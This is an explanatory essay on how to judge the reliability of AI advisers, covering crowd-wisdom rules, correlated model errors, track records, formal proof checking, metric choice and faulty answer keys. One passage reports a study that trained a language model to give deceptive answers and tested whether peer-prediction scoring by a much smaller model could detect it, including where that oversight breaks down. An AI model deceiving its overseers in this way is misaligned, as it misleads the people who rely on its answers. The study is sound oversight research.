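The average is a geometric mean. If 30 percent of people give an answer and people predicted on average that 20 percent would, everyone who gave that answer gets log(1.5), or about 0.41, for this part of the score. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions.

People can expect honest answers to score best because they treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who dislikes a product will usually expect dislike to be more common than others expect it to be. They will therefore see "dislike" as the answer most likely to turn out more common than people predicted. Prelec proved that, under the method's assumptions, this holds even for people who believe they are in the minority. A high score does not guarantee that an answer is true, since people can be honestly mistaken.

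Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same comparison to choose answers to factual questions. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose we ask 100 people if Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 say yes. Those 65 expect 90 percent to agree with them. The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that many people get this wrong, so they expect 80 percent to say yes. The average prediction is 86.5 percent for "yes" (0.65 × 90 + 0.35 × 80) and therefore 13.5 percent for "no". Since 35 percent actually said no, the rule correctly picks "no".

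Unlike the formula for three advisers, this rule works on a single question. MIT News reported that it made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority votes across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. The rule relies on informed people knowing about the common mistake and on those who make the mistake not knowing about the right answer. A mistaken minority can produce the same pattern. If 10 percent of people believe the Moon landings were faked, and people predict on average that 7 percent will say so, the rule will select that answer.

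The surprisingly popular rule transfers badly to language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) simulated four independent advisers that were right between 60 and 90 percent of the time on two-option questions. They calculated each adviser's predictions of the others' answers from how often each pair had matched on other questions, rather than asking for the predictions directly. A majority vote scored 85.1 percent, and the surprisingly popular rule scored 79.9 percent. The rule corrects a crowd whose popular answer is often wrong, so when most advisers are usually right, it discounts votes that should count fully.

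Ai and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy from agreement among the models and weighted its vote accordingly. With two options and independent errors, the best weight for an adviser who is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). Advisers who are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time get weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so the two weaker advisers together narrowly outvote the best one. In tests with four real models, weighted voting raised accuracy from 72.2 to 73.7 percent on predicting which of two replies people prefer, and from 89.3 to 90.4 percent on a general knowledge test.

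These gains are small, and shared errors limit them, because a better way of combining answers can't recover the correct one if the advisers mostly agree on a wrong one. When Ai and colleagues looked only at knowledge questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, weighted voting scored 24.8 percent and majority voting scored 17.2 percent. In Kohli's main test, Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7 percent, slightly worse than the 72.0 percent for an ordinary vote.

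### Scoring advisers by each other's answers

Peer prediction, a family of methods that includes Prelec's, rewards an adviser whose answers help to predict what other advisers say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it to evaluate and train language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one adviser's answer is, first without and then with a look at another adviser's answer to the same question:

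score for A = log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

If A's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to B's answer from 20 to 40 percent, A scores log 2, or about 0.69. The expert doesn't need to know the correct answer. An informative answer should help the expert predict even mistaken answers, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make.

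Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. They also had a small model grade answers directly. This was worse than guessing when the deceptive models were five to twenty times the size of the grader, while peer prediction still worked when they were over a hundred times the size of the expert.

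This is encouraging for people who must judge systems that know more than they do, but the setting was favourable because only one of the four copies that supplied the training answers had instructions to deceive. The proofs cover an adviser that lies while the others are honest, but not advisers that coordinate. Advisers that sincerely hold the same false belief also predict one another well, so they can earn high scores without coordinating. The method is therefore better suited to detecting a dishonest or uninformative adviser than to detecting a mistake they all share.

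### Choosing advisers that differ

The obvious way to get independent opinions is to use models from different companies. It helps a little. The table compares the average error correlation for pairs of models from the same family with that for pairs from different families:

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
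| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

For the last row, researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, while the other rows use written answers. In all four studies, models from different families shared many errors. In Kohli's study, each of the three most closely related pairs joined models from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

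A less related adviser can also be less accurate. Suppose B is right 80 percent of the time and its errors have a correlation of 0.42 with A's, while D is right 65 percent of the time and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with A's. By the formula for shared error, replacing B with D raises the share of questions that both advisers get wrong from 7 percent to almost 8, because D's extra mistakes outweigh its greater independence. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in real models. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent under one way of reading the verdicts, but slightly raised it under another.

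In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) choose models by how they write. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller a compression program could make two models' replies by compressing them together. Replies that share patterns compress well together. After correcting for length and the characters used, they selected groups of five models whose replies had the least in common. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen at random. This method needs no answer key, but it removed only about one in ten wrong answers.

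Few people will run a compression program before asking for advice, and the museum conservators would gain more from looking for evidence outside the chatbots. If three AI systems recommend cold storage for the new plastic, the conservators should ask each for its sources, in separate conversations. If all three rely on the same handbook, the conservators have only one opinion and should read the handbook. They could then ask a polymer chemist who has not seen the replies, or cool a spare fragment and see whether it cracks. Testing the fragment is the more independent check, because the chemist may have read the same handbook.

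## Using a track record from tasks that can be checked

Cooling a spare fragment tests a single recommendation. The conservators may also have a record of the AI system's advice on dozens of other objects, whose condition later showed whether the advice was right. If they use that record to judge the system's advice on the new plastic, they assume that success on tested tasks carries over to an untested one. Even a long record does little to support that assumption if the tested tasks were of a different kind.

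### When a record carries over

The new task has to resemble the old ones in its inputs, the skills it requires and the adviser's incentives. Inputs are the easiest to compare. In the earlier example, the system was right 90 percent of the time overall, but 95 percent on common plastics and 45 percent on rare ones. Someone who asks about rare plastics nine times out of ten should expect it to be right 50 percent of the time (0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 45). They can make this adjustment only if the record lists the plastic in each question and includes enough rare ones.

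Questions on one subject may require different skills. The system can answer a question about PVC by repeating published advice, but it must work out the answer for a plastic that nobody has described. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' accuracy varied widely between prediction tasks built from the same data set, and that success on some tasks often failed to carry over to another. A model that predicts people's incomes well from a survey might therefore predict their commuting times badly. The models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were a comparatively unreliable guide to their performance.

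An adviser's incentives include its instructions, its training and the interests of whoever runs it. When Jones and colleagues had an adviser give four correct answers and then argue for a wrong one, its instructions changed but its inputs and skills stayed much the same. Similarly, a system run by a company that sells refrigerated storage might identify plastics accurately and still recommend cold storage too often.

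People may not notice such a difference, because they tend to expect an AI system to choose as a person would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to other people's choices than to the model's.

### Gaps between the things a system knows

A high average can also hide large differences between similar tasks. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, represents tasks as points along a line. The AI system knows the right answer at some points and estimates the answers in between. For a task at distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b on the other, its expected squared error is:

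ab / (a + b)

Halfway across a gap of length 2 this is 0.5, and halfway across a gap of length 8 it is 2. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But the long gaps make up 80 percent of the bridge, so the average gap someone experiences while crossing is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Doubling the number of pylons halves every gap, but the long gaps still make up 80 percent of the crossing. In this model, a better system makes smaller errors, but it is no easier to tell where they will be.

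The difference between 5 and 6.8 metres arises only if a test counts every gap equally. A test that drew tasks at random from the person's own work would give the right average, though it wouldn't show which gap the next task falls in. Someone who could see the pylons could use the system near them and avoid it elsewhere. The conservators might try this by relying on the system more for plastics that resemble well-documented ones, but plastics that seem similar to a chemist may not be similar for the system.

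### Expecting an AI system to be good at what people are good at

People usually judge which tasks are similar, and which are hard, from their experience of other people. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise about language models. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. In a statistical model of their judgements, the chance of a revision was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

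People can generalise reasonably from a model's past answers and still be wrong. After seeing Llama-2, an older model, correctly track football players swapping positions in one puzzle, people became more confident that it would solve an almost identical one, but it failed.

Vafa and colleagues show that such failures can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can answer only arithmetic questions, while another can also answer questions on multivariable calculus but not on simpler, single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic will use it only for that and get no wrong answers. If the same user concludes that the second model can do all of mathematics and asks it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

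They found some evidence of this in real models. Among eight language models, GPT-4's performance matched people's expectations best if people relied on a model whenever they thought it more than 50 percent likely to be right. It matched them worst if people required 99 percent confidence. The evidence is weak because the scores at 99 percent ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from zero to one, and people formed each expectation after seeing only one answer.

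Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested more directly whether people apply human standards of difficulty to AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT solved 82 percent and people 67 percent, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail on problems people found hard. Other participants then predicted how a person or ChatGPT would do. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, predictions fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants therefore relied on human difficulty about half as much when predicting ChatGPT's performance as when predicting a person's, when they should not have relied on it for ChatGPT at all. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

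Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, 117 people assigned each of 60 problems to either humans or an AI, then learned whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. The best plan was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. With ten problems of each kind, this would solve 14.4 on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to humans. When the AI had a name and a humanlike style, 34 percent of participants ended up giving it everything and 55 percent chose the best plan. When it appeared as a plain "black box", the shares were 15 percent and 73 percent.

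A newer experiment found less evidence that people judge AI by human standards. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. The errors were all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as errors rose from one to three to five, but differed little between people who saw errors on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw them on complex ones (25 cents).

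Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a pattern of errors unlike a human's if they can see it clearly. The pattern was easy to see here because the errors depended on the size of the diagram. Bids fell surprisingly little, by about six cents, although a fall in the success rate from 90 to 50 percent lowers the expected value of a 50-cent reward by 20 cents. Participants may also have doubted their own ability, since they had to write the instructions for the tool.

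### One impression for every task

People also tend to form a single impression of a system and apply it across tasks. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much of people's impression of an AI system carries over from one task to the next, using the experiment described earlier. The system was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel planning and 90 percent on images, and the order of the tasks varied. Participants whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher.

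Biswas and colleagues treat resetting trust completely between tasks as the rational response. In their experiment, they had set the three accuracies themselves, so a good result on one task was no reason to expect a good result on the next. In ordinary use a complete reset would be too strict, since a system that does well at one task may be more capable in general. Someone who uses the same chatbot for letters, recipes and tax questions could still keep a separate count of its errors for each.

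### Debugging an AI system before relying on it

Someone with no record of an AI system's performance on a task might create one by looking for the system's faults. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether this improves reliance. In the study, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's verdict with the ten most influential words highlighted, and answered again. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each of two rounds.

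Between the rounds, about three-quarters of the participants debugged the system on eight other reviews. They corrected its highlighting, decided whether its verdict was right, and then learned the answer. The rest judged eight reviews without feedback.

Debugging did not help people estimate the AI's accuracy. Their own accuracy fell from 67 to 63 percent, and they switched to the AI's answer in 28 percent of disagreements, down from 34 percent. Across all the groups, participants estimated that the AI had been right on about 5.8 of ten reviews in each round, so they underestimated it before and after.

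The choice of debugging cases probably contributed to the drop in reliance. He and colleagues chose reviews on which the AI was right only half the time, to encourage a critical attitude rather than convey the AI's accuracy. Anyone who took those eight reviews as typical had a good reason to rely on the AI less. Tiredness may also have played a part, since the study compared the same people before and after debugging and sessions lasted 51 minutes on average. Looking for faults can teach people what the faults look like, but people need to check randomly chosen cases to learn how common faults are.

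### What a run of clean checks is worth

Suppose a person picks n of a system's answers at random, checks them and finds no errors. If the true error rate is e, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − e)ⁿ. With 60 checks and an error rate of 5 percent, it is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. A person who finds no errors in 60 checks can therefore put the error rate below about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, because a higher rate would rarely produce such a result. For other numbers of checks, the limit is roughly 3/n:

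| Random checks without an error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A single error among the 60 raises the limit to 7.7 percent. If the checker misses half of all errors, the limit after a clean run of 60 is 9.7 percent. Even a 5 percent error rate means 50 wrong answers per thousand, and the calculation does not show how serious they are.

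The limit also applies only to the set of answers the person sampled from. It may not hold after the company updates the system or the person starts asking about something else. For example, finding no errors in sixty answers about common plastics sets no limit on the error rate for rare plastics.

### When only some of the answers can be checked

Often nobody can draw a random sample, because only some of the answers have outcomes that anyone can observe. Suppose the bank's system has made 1,000 lending decisions. The bank can check the 600 approvals, because it sees who repays, and finds that 1 percent of them (six) were errors. It can't check the 400 refusals. If they were all correct, the system made six errors in total, or 0.6 percent. If they were all wrong, it made 406, or 40.6 percent. In general:

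overall error rate = (share checked × error rate among checked) + (share unchecked × error rate among unchecked)

The range is always as wide as the unchecked share, here 40 percentage points, and studying the 600 approvals more carefully won't narrow it. The bank could lower the upper limit to 2.6 percent by assuming that refusals are wrong at most five times as often as approvals, or to 8.6 percent by assuming at most twenty times as often. Nothing in the repayment records supports either assumption, and refusals and approvals may well have very different error rates, since the system refuses applicants because they look different from the ones it approves.

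A small random sample of the refusals helps much more. If the bank lends to 60 of the 400 refused applicants and 20 of them repay, it can estimate that between about 21 and 45 percent of the refusals were wrong. The overall error rate then lies between about 9 and 19 percent, well above the 1 percent seen among approvals. The drawback is that the other 40 borrowers default.

### Checking steps and early signs

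When nobody can check a whole answer, people may still be able to check parts of it. Suppose the system's advice on the new plastic depends on ten steps, such as identifying the material, listing its additives and predicting how they react in the cold. The conservators confirm eight of the steps with laboratory tests and reference works. If each of the other two has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10 percent, whether or not their errors are related.

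The best source for the 5 percent figure is a record of similar steps. The eight confirmed steps may be a poor source, because the steps that people can check are often routine. Even if every step is correct, the advice can fail if it leaves something out, such as a metal fitting that will corrode in cold, damp air. The conservators should therefore list what the answer needs to cover before they read the system's breakdown of the problem.

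Another option is to wait for an early outcome. The museum can examine a stored fragment after six months, even though it can't wait twenty years to see how the plastic ages. Suppose 90 percent of older plastics that lasted twenty years looked sound after six months, but so did 60 percent of those that failed later. If the conservators initially gave the storage method a 50 percent chance of success, a sound fragment raises that to 60 percent (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30)). A damaged one lowers it to 20 percent (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20)).

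Early damage would therefore be a stronger reason to change the method than early success would be to keep it. Both figures assume that early condition predicts later condition as well for the new plastic as it did for the older ones. The museum can't confirm that until the twenty years are over. A court that uses re-arrests within three months to judge two-year predictions faces the same problem, because people re-arrested early may differ from those re-arrested later.

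### Formal proof and the Yang–Mills case

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument if someone writes it in a formal language. Lean is a widely used language of this kind, and its checking program accepts a proof only if each step follows from the language's rules. A reader who trusts Lean does not need to trust whoever wrote the proof or know how often they have been right before.

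In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, notes that about 45 percent of them came with Lean code. Three papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error, so the error rate among the roughly 400 papers without code is at least about 0.75 percent. The papers with code can't provide an upper limit, for the same reason that the bank's approvals couldn't.

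Lean code is strong evidence, but it still needs some checking. Lean has had a soundness bug, a kind of fault that can let a program accept a false proof. Xena also advises readers to test AI-generated code before relying on it, and says that in many cases, including OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet done so systematically.

OpenAI's most closely examined result concerns pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's AI proved that the theory exists, meaning that its mathematics is well defined. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof before its release. According to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, the written material ran to 1,147 pages. The committee planned to release the Lean version first.

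Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) checked this proof and explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for the experts was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". For example, suppose someone announces a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal statement requires only two whole numbers. Lean would correctly accept a proof of that trivial statement, but the announced result would remain unproved.

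The experts therefore compared the formal definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and compared the formal version with the written argument, as Douglas and colleagues had described in a statement earlier in November. They found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

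Checking the definitions still depends on human judgement. If all five experts had overlooked the same flaw in a definition, Lean would not have exposed it. But five specialists comparing a few definitions with standard ones are much less likely to miss an error than readers following more than a thousand pages of argument.

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. If human researchers had already done much of the groundwork, the proof adds less to the AI's track record, because it is weaker evidence of how the AI would do on a problem where nobody had. Lean cannot detect missing credit, which does not affect a proof's validity.

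*Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), describes the existence of the Yang–Mills theory as one part of a wider AI result that also concerns quantum chromodynamics, the full theory of the strong force, and completions of the Standard Model of particle physics. On November 25 the committee released all the remaining material it held, with each item marked as unassessed. The first proof gives readers some reason to take these items seriously, but an expert still has to compare each item's formal statement with the claim.

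Few other questions allow this kind of check. Nobody has a formal definition of a well-preserved plastic, so the conservators could at most verify a calculation within the advice, such as how much a part will shrink at a given temperature. They would still have to judge whether the calculation applies to the actual object.

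## Choosing which reliability score to believe: second-level bias

Most people still need a record on the right kind of task summarized as a number before they can use it, and the same record can produce very different numbers. The bank could truthfully tell its loan officer that the system is 90 percent accurate, that its F1 score is 0.95 or that its Matthews correlation is 0.19. An officer who hears only the F1 score will probably rely on the system more than one who hears only the Matthews correlation, so whoever picks the score also influences reliance.

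### One record, three scores

Suppose the bank once lent to 1,000 applicants whatever the system recommended, so it knows which of them repaid:

| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| System predicted repayment | 890 (true positives, TP) | 90 (false positives, FP) |
| System predicted default | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 10 (true negatives, TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right, here 900 out of 1,000, or 0.90. The F1 score combines two other measures. Precision is the share of predicted repayers who did repay (890 of 980, or 91 percent), and recall is the share of actual repayers the system identified (890 of 900, or 99 percent). F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either is low:

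F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 1,780 / 1,880 = 0.95

The true negatives do not appear in this formula. The Matthews correlation uses all four counts. It runs from −1, when every prediction is wrong, through 0, when predictions and outcomes are unrelated, to 1, when every prediction is right:

Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] = 8,000 / 42,000 = 0.19

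The Matthews correlation is low because the system missed 90 of the 100 defaulters. A bank that approved everybody would also have been right 90 percent of the time, with a slightly higher F1 than the system's. F1 also depends on which outcome counts as positive. If the bank treats default as the positive outcome, the same predictions have an F1 of 0.17, while accuracy and the Matthews correlation stay the same.

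It would be too quick to conclude that the Matthews correlation is the score to believe. Compare a second system that catches 60 of the 100 defaulters but turns away 100 good customers:

| | Approve everyone | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 (by convention) | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Defaulters caught, of 100 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
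| Good customers refused, of 900 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy and F1 are higher for the first system, and the Matthews correlation is higher for the second. Switching to the second loses the bank the profit on 90 good loans but prevents 50 defaults, so it pays if a default costs more than 1.8 times what a good loan earns. None of the three scores gives that figure. Applicants might object to the second system even if it saves the bank money, because it wrongly refuses ten times as many of them.

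The officer only needs to know how much to trust a recommendation to refuse. The first system recommended 20 refusals, of which 10 (50 percent) were correct. The second recommended 160, of which 60 (38 percent) were correct. So the system with the lower Matthews correlation is more trustworthy when it recommends a refusal, though it recommends very few.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of test cases, as it did with the common and rare plastics. If half of the applicants had defaulted instead of a tenth, and the first system still correctly classified 99 percent of repayers and 10 percent of defaulters, its accuracy would have been about 54 percent.

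### Bias in applying a standard and in choosing one

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two levels of bias. First-level bias is applying a standard unevenly, as when a lender demands payslips from one group of applicants and waives them for another. Second-level bias is bias in choosing the standard. For example, a lender might demand payslips from everyone because it expects the rule to keep out a group whose members mostly earn cash. Because the lender applies the rule evenly, a check for uneven treatment would not detect the bias.

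Nozick also separated discrimination from arbitrariness, though only in passing. Discrimination, in this sense, is intentional and aims to exclude certain cases. Arbitrariness covers the rest, including choices that nobody thought about. Philosophers writing about automated decisions have since combined the two distinctions into four types:

| | Discrimination | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| First level (applying a standard) | A lender waives the payslip rule for everyone except the group it wants to keep out | A device for measuring blood oxygen overestimates it more often in Black patients than in white ones |
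| Second level (choosing a standard) | A lender adopts the payslip rule to keep that group out | A developer reports F1 because the previous project did |

Discrimination in this technical sense can be legitimate. A bank discriminates when it picks its standards to exclude people who can't repay, and its depositors would want it to. Arbitrariness comes in degrees. A developer who compared five scores and had a reason for choosing one made a less arbitrary choice than a developer who knew of only one.

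A vendor who reports a score of 0.95 because 0.19 would deter buyers comes close to second-level discrimination, since the vendor wants to hide the missed defaulters. If a developer reports 0.95 out of habit, the choice is merely arbitrary, but it misleads the buyer just as much.

### Why the choice escapes notice

Statistical tests can often expose first-level bias, because they compare how one standard was applied to different groups. They can't show whether the standard was a good one, since every such test needs a standard of its own. Nozick's example was graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a much lower share of women than of men overall. Individual departments admitted the two at about the same rate, but women applied mostly to departments that turned most applicants away. This cleared the admissions committees of first-level discrimination, but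 Nozick pointed out that the university might have kept those departments small because their students were women. He did not claim that it had, and checking would have required investigating how the university allocated its money, which the admission figures did not show.

For AI systems, the arbitrary kind is probably common, because many standards arise without anyone choosing them. Developers test on data that already exist, prefer large data sets to small ones and reuse the measures from their last project. As a result, they unintentionally leave out groups and countries with little data.

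Later events usually correct at least some of these choices. If a weather service chose a flattering score, its users would still notice when it rained on a day forecast to be dry. The bank never learns whether it was right to refuse someone. When the right decision never becomes known, the score may be the only evidence of how well the system is doing, and no outcome will show whether that score is wrong.

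### Fairness measures that cannot all be equal

Better scrutiny doesn't always lead to one right standard. A bank that wants to treat two groups of applicants equally could try to equalise three things: the share of good customers it approves, the share of defaulters it approves, and the share of approved applicants who repay. Chouldechova (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) proved results showing that these generally conflict. Here is a system that equalises two of them across groups of 1,000:

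| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Good customers approved | 720 (90%) | 450 (90%) |
| Defaulters approved | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 720 of 800 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |

The third differs by a factor of four. To see why it has to, let p be the share of a group that would repay. The counts in the table are then tied together by:

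share of defaulters approved = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

If precision and recall are the same for both groups but p differs, the left side must also differ, unless the system approves no defaulters. The bank could lower group A's figure to 10 percent by approving only 20 of its defaulters. But then 97 percent of approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with 90 percent in group B.

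A vendor who says this system treats the groups equally and a critic who says it doesn't can therefore both be telling the truth. Both have calculated correctly, but they disagree about which errors matter most, and the bank has to settle that on grounds other than arithmetic.

### Measuring cost instead of need

Sometimes the standard measures something other than what the decision-maker cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a commercial system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The system ranked patients by their predicted health costs. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so at any given risk score, Black patients were sicker. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from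 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The system predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed a test against costs. People often describe the case as uneven treatment, which is accurate if the standard was supposed to be need. The sicker patients would still have missed out even if the cost predictions had been perfect. Cost was an attractive substitute because insurers already record it, while measuring illness takes more work.

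### When the answer key is wrong

All of these scores are calculated as if the answer key were correct. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations that expert physicists supplied, along with their solutions. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right when it could search the web. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with the AI's.

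Other tests have the same problem. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six widely used physics benchmarks. On the three that drew on published exercises, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent model errors to a faulty question, reference solution or grader, and only four to the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference solution expressed the same quantity as √6P/18.

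The corrections changed scores a lot. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to be very hard, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47 to 79 percent, although the 79 percent covers only the 116 questions that remained from the original 202. On CMT-Benchmark, the physicists kept 49 of 50 questions and repaired 29 of them, and the same model's score rose from 61 to 87 percent.

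These audits probably favour the models. For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which all the model's attempts had been marked wrong. This could reveal correct answers that had been marked wrong, but not wrong answers that had been accepted because they matched an error in the key. Chandra and colleagues' discovery has a similar limit, since it also began with answers marked wrong. A random sample of all the answers would have given both kinds of marking error an equal chance of being found.

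Still, the results suggest that the adviser can serve as a check on the expert, although people usually assume the reverse. Scoring an adviser against an expert's answers measures the adviser's agreement with that expert. As the adviser improves, the expert's mistakes will account for a growing share of their disagreements.

### When expert opinion is the only key

Choices about which research to pursue are harder to score than a physics calculation, which has a right answer that the experts could go back and find. Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents don't seem to share physicists' taste in problems, but had no way to quantify this.

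In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure such taste in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model's score is how often it prefers the proposal the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher.

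That 77 percent depends partly on how the benchmark's designers chose the pairs. Before discussion, the researchers agreed an estimated 53 percent of the time, close to chance. Keeping only strongly confident preferences from after the discussion raised agreement to 68 percent, and requiring a gap of at least two points between the proposals raised it to 77. This filtering is a sensible way to get a usable answer key, but it removes the close calls, where a research manager would most want advice.

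If each pair has a better proposal, and the labels and the other researcher are equally accurate and err independently, the agreement formula from the earlier sections implies that 77 percent agreement means each is right about 87 percent of the time. A model that was always right would then score only about 87 percent. If the researchers share a prejudice about which methods work, a model without that prejudice would lose points. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which may be too little for a considered opinion.

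Other benchmarks of research judgement use different answer keys. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how closely a model's proposals match what researchers went on to publish. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how fast they gather citations, and recommends this measure partly because it requires no experts. Both could reward a model for predicting research fashions. However, experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, so IdeaTaste's answer key agrees to some extent with expert opinion.

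*SoundnessBench* (2026) scores the same model outputs against two keys, one derived from conference reviews and the other from experts who read only the proposals. Its results include a real case much like the bank's. By the experts' key, the language model Llama-3.3-70B correctly classified all of the sound proposals but only 5.4 percent of the unsound ones, so it would be about 91 percent accurate on a set in which nine proposals in ten were sound. With a more aggressive prompt, it correctly classified 74 percent of the sound proposals and 56 percent of the unsound ones. Its accuracy on the same set would fall to about 73 percent, but it would be far more useful for weeding out bad ideas.

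### What people do with a stated score

People respond to a reliability score, at least when it is high. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates with a model's help. They told some people nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of the time on earlier data. People told 90 or 95 percent switched to the model's predictions more often than the rest. Those told 60 or 70 percent behaved much like those told nothing.

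All four figures were true, even though everyone saw the same 40 predictions. The researchers had built four models that scored 60, 70, 90 and 95 percent on a set of 500 other people but made identical predictions for these 40 dates. People therefore had different reasons to follow the same advice.

Halfway through, people learned that the model had been right on 80 percent of the first 20 dates. After that, the stated accuracy explained 1.4 percent of the variation in how often people switched, down from 6.1 percent. In a follow-up with 757 people, the stated accuracy had no detectable effect once people learned that the model had been right only 55 percent of the time. When people never see outcomes, nothing weakens the stated score's influence in this way, so a badly chosen score probably does more harm.

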